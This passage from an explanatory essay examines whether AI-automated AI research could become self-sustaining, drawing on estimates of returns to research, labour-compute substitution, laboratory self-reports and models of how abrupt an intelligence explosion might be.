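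Broad capability will accelerate too only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to it. Suppose the total elasticity of the software loop is 1.1, but each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of further efficiency gains on broad capability by 0.2%. Subtracting 0.2 from 1.1 leaves 0.9, which is below the threshold. Software research would then accelerate while growth in broad capability slowed. A shortage of data from fields where work is hard to check could cause this.

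## How strong the research feedback is measured to be

If AI did all the research and compute stayed fixed, software progress would keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research, were above 1. Nobody can observe that situation yet, so economists estimate r from years when people did the research, by comparing how fast a technology improved with how fast research effort grew.

### Returns to research in different fields

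When productivity and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of productivity divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity in the United States grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated an r of 0.25 in *Estimating Idea Production*, using a statistical model that allows for random variation. At an r of 0.25, each doubling of productivity takes four doublings of research effort.

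When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six fits implied that extra research slows progress. They concluded that the data give only weak evidence that this measure of research effort affects productivity at all.

Software has usually improved faster than the effort spent on it has grown. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) collect Epoch AI's central estimates for five kinds of software.

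| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The estimate for image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant of the five, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its input is the number of researchers in the field and its output is the saving in training compute, so it doesn't measure any reduction in the compute needed to run finished models.

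For the chess estimate, Erdil and colleagues followed the Stockfish program from 2013 to 2024 and counted each gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, so the result depends on that conversion. Progress jumped in 2020, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network, and one such jump can greatly affect an estimate based on eleven years of data.

Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures by judgement. They think that adding gains from better prompting and fine-tuning to those from better training could double r, and that counting new abilities as well as lower costs could double it again. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But past researchers also had more compute every year, and allowing for fixed hardware lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2.

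In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates of r for three areas of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives their central values as between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty was again wide enough that r could be above or below 1, and Ho and Whitfill argued that the measures of research input were flawed. For example, a count of papers on language models leaves out ideas that came from image recognition, and a count of one company's staff leaves out what the company learned from universities.

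The choice of input measure matters because a narrow, new field grows faster than the wider field. Suppose efficiency triples every year. If the number of relevant researchers also triples, r is 1. If the relevant group is broader and only doubles, r is 1.6. Erdil and colleagues hoped to learn from the data which input measure to use, but often no measure predicted progress significantly better than assuming that research effort has no effect.

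These studies therefore make it plausible that r is above 1 for AI software, but they don't establish it. They also provide little evidence about what happens when the research workforce grows a thousandfold within a few years, because no field has grown that fast.

### Can researchers replace compute?

An r above 1 is not enough if research also needs more and more chips. Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, was 2.58 when they counted raw compute and −0.10 when they counted near-frontier experiments. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

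The same behaviour by the laboratories can produce either value of σ, depending on whether research input is measured in compute or in near-frontier experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wages stay constant, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and laboratories respond by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. A tenfold change in relative prices has then led to a hundredfold change in compute per employee, so σ is 2. But suppose the leading models also become 100 times larger. Each employee can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The number of experiments per employee has stayed the same despite the change in price, so σ is 0.

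Which is right depends on whether new ideas need to be tested at frontier scale. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed ability to extrapolate from smaller models doesn't remove the bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many tests, but that multiple stops growing unless its methods of extrapolation keep improving.

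The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this amounts to assuming a constant number of frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, with most of the rest going to experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

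Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Whether the loop sustains itself could easily depend on the degree of substitution. If σ is 1, r must be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training leading models. If that is also labour's share of research, Ho and Whitfill's central values for r fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

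### A calibration of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most complete attempt to estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The returns to research, r, is set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have laboratories' staff and chips.

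Another is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. Based on past data, each doubling adds about 4.5 points to the index.

They have almost no direct evidence for the remaining quantity, the effect of capability on research effort, so they work out how large it would have to be. With r at 1, doubling efficiency must double research effort. Doubling efficiency adds only 4.5 points of capability, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

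Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a roughly fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

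The result is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the result under different published estimates of how fast efficiency grows, with the other original figures unchanged, including a tripling of research effort each year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | r | Gain in research effort needed per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
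| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |

The highest estimate already puts the loop above the threshold. It covers all the techniques used to build a model, while the threefold estimate covers only the initial stage of training. But research effort may also have accelerated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing tenfold a year, r falls back to 1.

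An average over 16 points also hides recent changes. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent gain per point would be above the 15% threshold. The effect may also grow, partly because a more capable model can do more kinds of research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Estimates of r based on the cost of training mostly leave out the second effect.

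Laboratory budgets offer another way to estimate the missing quantity. Older research on trading training compute against running compute implies that one index point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent running them. For the loop to sustain itself, that share would have to be about half if the gain is 30%, and even the entire budget would fall just short if it is 15%. No laboratory publishes the share, but OpenAI's 100-fold rise implies that coding models used at most 1% of its research compute at the start of 2026, because no share can exceed 100%.

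In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain relationship in the model is how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold, but they cite this calibration, so their statement doesn't independently support it.

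### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published several figures about their own use of AI in research. The ones in the table are all self-reported and measure quite different things.

| Company | What it measured | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
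| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | How often Claude chose a better next step in a research project than people did | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on running coding models internally | 100-fold growth in six months |

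In September 2026 OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from both companies, note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

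The share of code written by AI is the most widely quoted of these figures and probably the least useful for judging the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and the rest is spent choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. If AI instantly writes 80% of the code, the project takes 76% as long, so research is about 32% faster. Raising the share to 100% would make it only another 9% faster. The share could also stay at 80% while better code made the whole project much faster. Counting lines can also mislead because an agent may write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

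The share of work that Claude "leads" is more informative because it covers more than coding. But the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much more research each improvement in AI makes possible, and a share of the work being done doesn't measure that. If people hand over a quarter of their tasks and spend the time they save on less important ones, the share rises with little effect on progress.

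Anthropic has also looked for an effect on the pace of its progress, and reported no sustained doubling due to AI. This is consistent with its staff's estimate of a fourfold gain in productivity if labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, because total effort then rises only 1.6-fold. The staff may also have overestimated their gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely.

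### How far away the threshold might be

Estimates of how far the feedback is from the threshold differ severalfold. In the calibration, the effect of capability on research would need to be about 1.8 times as strong. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger.

Less generous assumptions bring the calibration close to Naam's range. If Anthropic's fourfold gain applies only to labour, and labour is a third of research effort, the effect of capability would have to be about 5.3 times as strong. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, respondents reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains are spread over the same 16 points and apply to all research effort, the effect would have to be between 3.6 and 7.3 times as strong. Naam's figure is therefore quite compatible with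 the available data. It would be too pessimistic if most of the productivity gain is recent, or if the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress is right.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to take the opposite view. He wrote the same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The disagreement may be partly about terms. According to the note published by METR, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. AI that speeds up research by half would count in the first sense, even if the feedback loop were well below the threshold.

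### A test of the loop itself

Most existing studies compare working with AI to working without it, which shows the total benefit of AI but not the benefit of the next improvement. A laboratory could measure this second benefit by randomly assigning models of different capability to research teams, giving the teams equal budgets for experiments, and comparing how much each team improved the efficiency of training. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this kind.

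Models one index point apart would be too similar, because the trial would have to distinguish a 15% gain in research effort from a 9% gain. With models ten points apart, the threshold corresponds to a 4.7-fold gain and the 9% estimate to a 2.4-fold gain, a difference that should be visible even with a modest number of teams. However, the result would be an average over perhaps eight months of progress, so the trial would need to be repeated as models improve.

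Changing the teams' compute budgets as well would show whether labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both would double progress but doubling the researchers alone would add only 10%, compute is a serious bottleneck. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than a trial, but managers do make this choice as part of their job.

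The laboratories could also narrow the uncertainty by publishing records they presumably already keep. The most useful would be the training compute of models released since 2024 and how the laboratories divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the share of technical advances that AI produced, which would measure the strength of the feedback loop much more closely than the share of code AI wrote.

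## How abrupt the crossing would be

Even if AI research became supercritical, progress might not speed up suddenly. In the standard model, with AI doing all the research and compute fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the last. The margin λ − β is positive when the returns to research, r, are above 1. If the first doubling takes six months and the margin is 0.1, the second takes 5.6 months. Infinitely many doublings would then take 6/(1 − 2^−0.1) months, or about seven and a half years.

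| Margin (λ − β) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time to the model's infinity | Rise in efficiency before growth is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | never | never |
| 0.1 | 5.6 months | 3.2 months | 7.5 years | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.25 | 5.0 months | 1.3 months | 3.1 years | 10,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months | 100-fold |

The pace of growth changes gradually as the margin passes zero. The second doubling takes 6.08 months at a margin of −0.02 and 5.92 months at +0.02, a difference of five days. At +0.02, the model predicts that software would take 36 years to reach infinity. With a small positive margin, software might also reach some practical limit long before growth became dramatically faster.

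Human population growth is a historical example of slow acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the following doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). More people produced more ideas for growing food, which supported still more people. Growth was faster than exponential, but it accelerated over many lifetimes.

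### Delay and exhaustion

Burtsev adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it produces. He models a small lead over the expected path of progress. Without feedback, this lead would shrink at some rate q, because later improvements are harder to find. With feedback, it changes at a rate of about q(R − 1)/(1 + qRd) when R is near 1, where R is the reproduction number and d is the delay.

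The lead's growth rate is zero at the critical point. With q at 0.5 per year, a delay of six months, and R at 1.05, the lead grows by only 2% a year and takes about 35 years to double, so at first nobody could distinguish this growth from ordinary progress.

More research effort raises q, but the rate of amplification can never exceed ln(R)/d, because the loop multiplies an improvement by R only once per development cycle. At R = 1.1, a lead takes at least 7.3 cycles to double, which is 3.6 years with six-month cycles and about seven months with one-month cycles. Delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile in much the same way.

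Amplification can also end by itself, because R falls back below 1 as a research method nears its limit. A new kind of model could raise the limit and restart amplification. Progress might then come in several bursts, with slower periods between them.

Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback on the same 0-to-1 capability scale, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. He assumed a delay of half a year and, to match surveys of experts, that AGI would take 24 years without feedback. The share of each gain that carries over to the next system starts at 50% and rises with capability.

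| Scenario | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weakly supercritical | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Only the weakly supercritical scenario crosses the threshold from below, since the two strongest start above it, with R at 1.5 and 3.75. Reducing the weakly supercritical scenario's feedback by a tenth would keep R below 1 throughout, but by the same equations the last interval would only lengthen from 12 years to about 14, so crossing the threshold matters much less here than how strong the feedback eventually becomes.

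Burtsev says these scenarios are not forecasts, and that there are no direct estimates of the strength of the feedback, the hardening, or how quickly more of each gain carries over. A baseline shorter than 24 years would shorten most of the times. A shortage of chips or electricity would lengthen them, because the main scenarios assume that infrastructure keeps up with software.

### Why singular growth needs ever-shorter rounds

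The standard model reaches infinity partly because it treats feedback as instantaneous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord instead divides progress into rounds, each with its own generation time. He proves that growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability grows without bound.

With a fixed generation time of six months, only ten rounds fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite, but its growth could still be an explosion for any practical purpose. Suppose each round adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and, after three years, about 11 trillion. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity in six months.

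In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. Suppose AIs do all the work of making computers faster and also run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. If every doubling took two years, speed would only quadruple in that time.

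If every generation took at least a month, speed would never become infinite in Solomonoff's model. But after about four years, it would be doubling every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year.

For capability to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time must also shrink fast enough from round to round. If round n takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so this can't happen. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and capability can become infinite in that time even if each round adds less than the one before.

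Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, estimated that training a leading model took about three months. New chip technology takes many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years to build. The three writers put the chance of a loop sustaining acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. By their estimates, the loops most likely to be supercritical are also the slowest.

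Ord therefore expects an explosion to have up to four phases:

1. Capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI shortens the generation time, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and growth slows.

How abrupt the change feels depends mostly on how long the second phase lasts. If the generation time falls from six months to one month and each round is 10% shorter than the last, this phase lasts about four years. If each round is 30% shorter, it lasts about seventeen months.

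### What measurements can't settle

Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, so later growth can make up for a slowdown, and a period of acceleration can end. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we make strong assumptions about the form of the feedback.

Suppose a measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A hyperbola fitted to the first two figures would reach infinity in the third month. If the growth rate instead keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

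Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, are more optimistic about monitoring. They propose that developers log measurements, certify a system as safe if it passes a test, and shut it down automatically if it crosses a threshold. By Ord's argument, such a certificate is reliable only if its assumptions about how the loop will behave outside the measured range are correct.

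Measurements still provide some evidence. Ord would count an elasticity above 1 in favour of an explosion and one below 1 against it. He also suggests watching how the elasticity changes and requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### Years of progress in one year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, attaches probabilities to how fast progress could become. Their simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Compute then stays fixed while AI improves its own software. The model draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

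| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress when parallel labour doubles (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

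In 57% of simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18%, at least ten years did. The chance of three years of progress within four months was 41%. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together produce in a year at the recent rate. The two writers assume that each contributed half, so three years of AI progress in one year requires six years of software progress.

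With every input at its median, most of the abruptness comes from the initial speed-up. Software progress starts at eight times its recent pace, and the loop raises that by only about 16%, to a peak after roughly three months. By then r has fallen below 1, so the loop is no longer supercritical. At the end of the year the pace is down to about twice the recent rate, but software has doubled about 26 times, compared with four times in a normal year.

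Davidson and Houlden admit that their inputs are largely guesses. They used their judgement to adjust Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, much as Eth and Davidson did, and arrived at a median r of 1.2. One of their sources for the initial speed-up was a survey of five researchers. They consider the distance to the limits especially uncertain, because it depends on how much more efficiently AI could learn than the human brain does. They warn that "garbage in, garbage out" applies, and that readers should take at most one significant figure of the results seriously.

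The result also depends on how well researchers can replace compute. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two, which sets no upper limit on the pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of about 0.83, under which even unlimited AI researchers could make software progress only about 30 times as fast as today. That cap would still allow the median speed-up, but not indefinite acceleration.

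### When the last human task goes

The simulation starts with full automation already in place, whereas real automation would probably arrive task by task. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect it to be gradual because research tasks vary and AI needs data on each kind. They define the transition as starting when an extra 1% of AI labour adds a tenth as much to progress as an extra 1% of human labour, and ending when it adds nine tenths as much. They think the transition could take anything from months to decades.

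A gradual rise in automation can still produce an abrupt speedup near the end. Suppose AI does its share of a project a thousand times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual speed. In the last column, experiments took 10% of the original time and can't go any faster.

| Share of human work AI has taken over | Speed of research with no other bottleneck | Speed with fixed experiment time |
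|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.2 |
| 99% | 91 | 9.1 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 9.9 |

If people are the only bottleneck, automating the final 1% makes research eleven times as fast. If the last human task were approving each experiment, a company could remove that task in a day. But if experiments also take time, automating the final 1% speeds research up by only 9%. The final step would therefore be abrupt only if nothing but people were holding research back.

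The difficulty of dividing research among many workers could be another bottleneck. But Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks replacing human researchers with AI could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, because copies of a model can share code and results without years of training. After that, the pace of progress would depend on how quickly coordination methods improved. If they improved too slowly, automation would raise the growth rate, but the rate would not keep rising indefinitely.

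Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual version, in which the boost from AI builds up over five years. The chance of three years' progress in one year was 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year was 32%. Gradual automation didn't prevent a fast period later, but they also gave this version a higher r and more room for improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradual automation.

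### What people would see month by month

The table gives the monthly growth in software efficiency in the standard model, if the first doubling takes six months.

| Month | Margin 0 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| 6 | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| 12 | 12% | 14% | 25% |
| 15 | 12% | 14% | 40% |
| 18 | 12% | 15% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | 15% | 840% |

The three cases are almost identical for the first six months. Even after a year, an observer using the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be able to tell them apart. If each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, the fastest case is about 2.4 points ahead of the steady one at that stage, which is within the index's error of about three points either way. By month 15 the lead is about six points and fairly clear, but the point at which the model goes to infinity is less than six months away.

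Customers would see separate releases instead of a continuous curve. In the fastest case, with a release every six months, software efficiency doubles before the first, rises 2.9-fold before the second and almost 12-fold before the third. The third would probably feel like a jump, although efficiency rose continuously inside the laboratory. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky makes the related point that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once people know what to measure, even if it didn't at the time.

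A fast continuous rise could leave people as little time as a jump. Ord observes that if AI made its own development ten times as fast, without any further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of progress in technology generally could fit into a decade, even without a software feedback loop.

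Ord also worries that safety research and public debate would not speed up as much as AI capability. Each new release would be a larger step, so society would learn less from the problems of slightly weaker systems. At today's pace, an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length takes roughly 18 to 29 months to rise from 10% to 90%. At ten times the pace, that rise would take 8 to 13 weeks.
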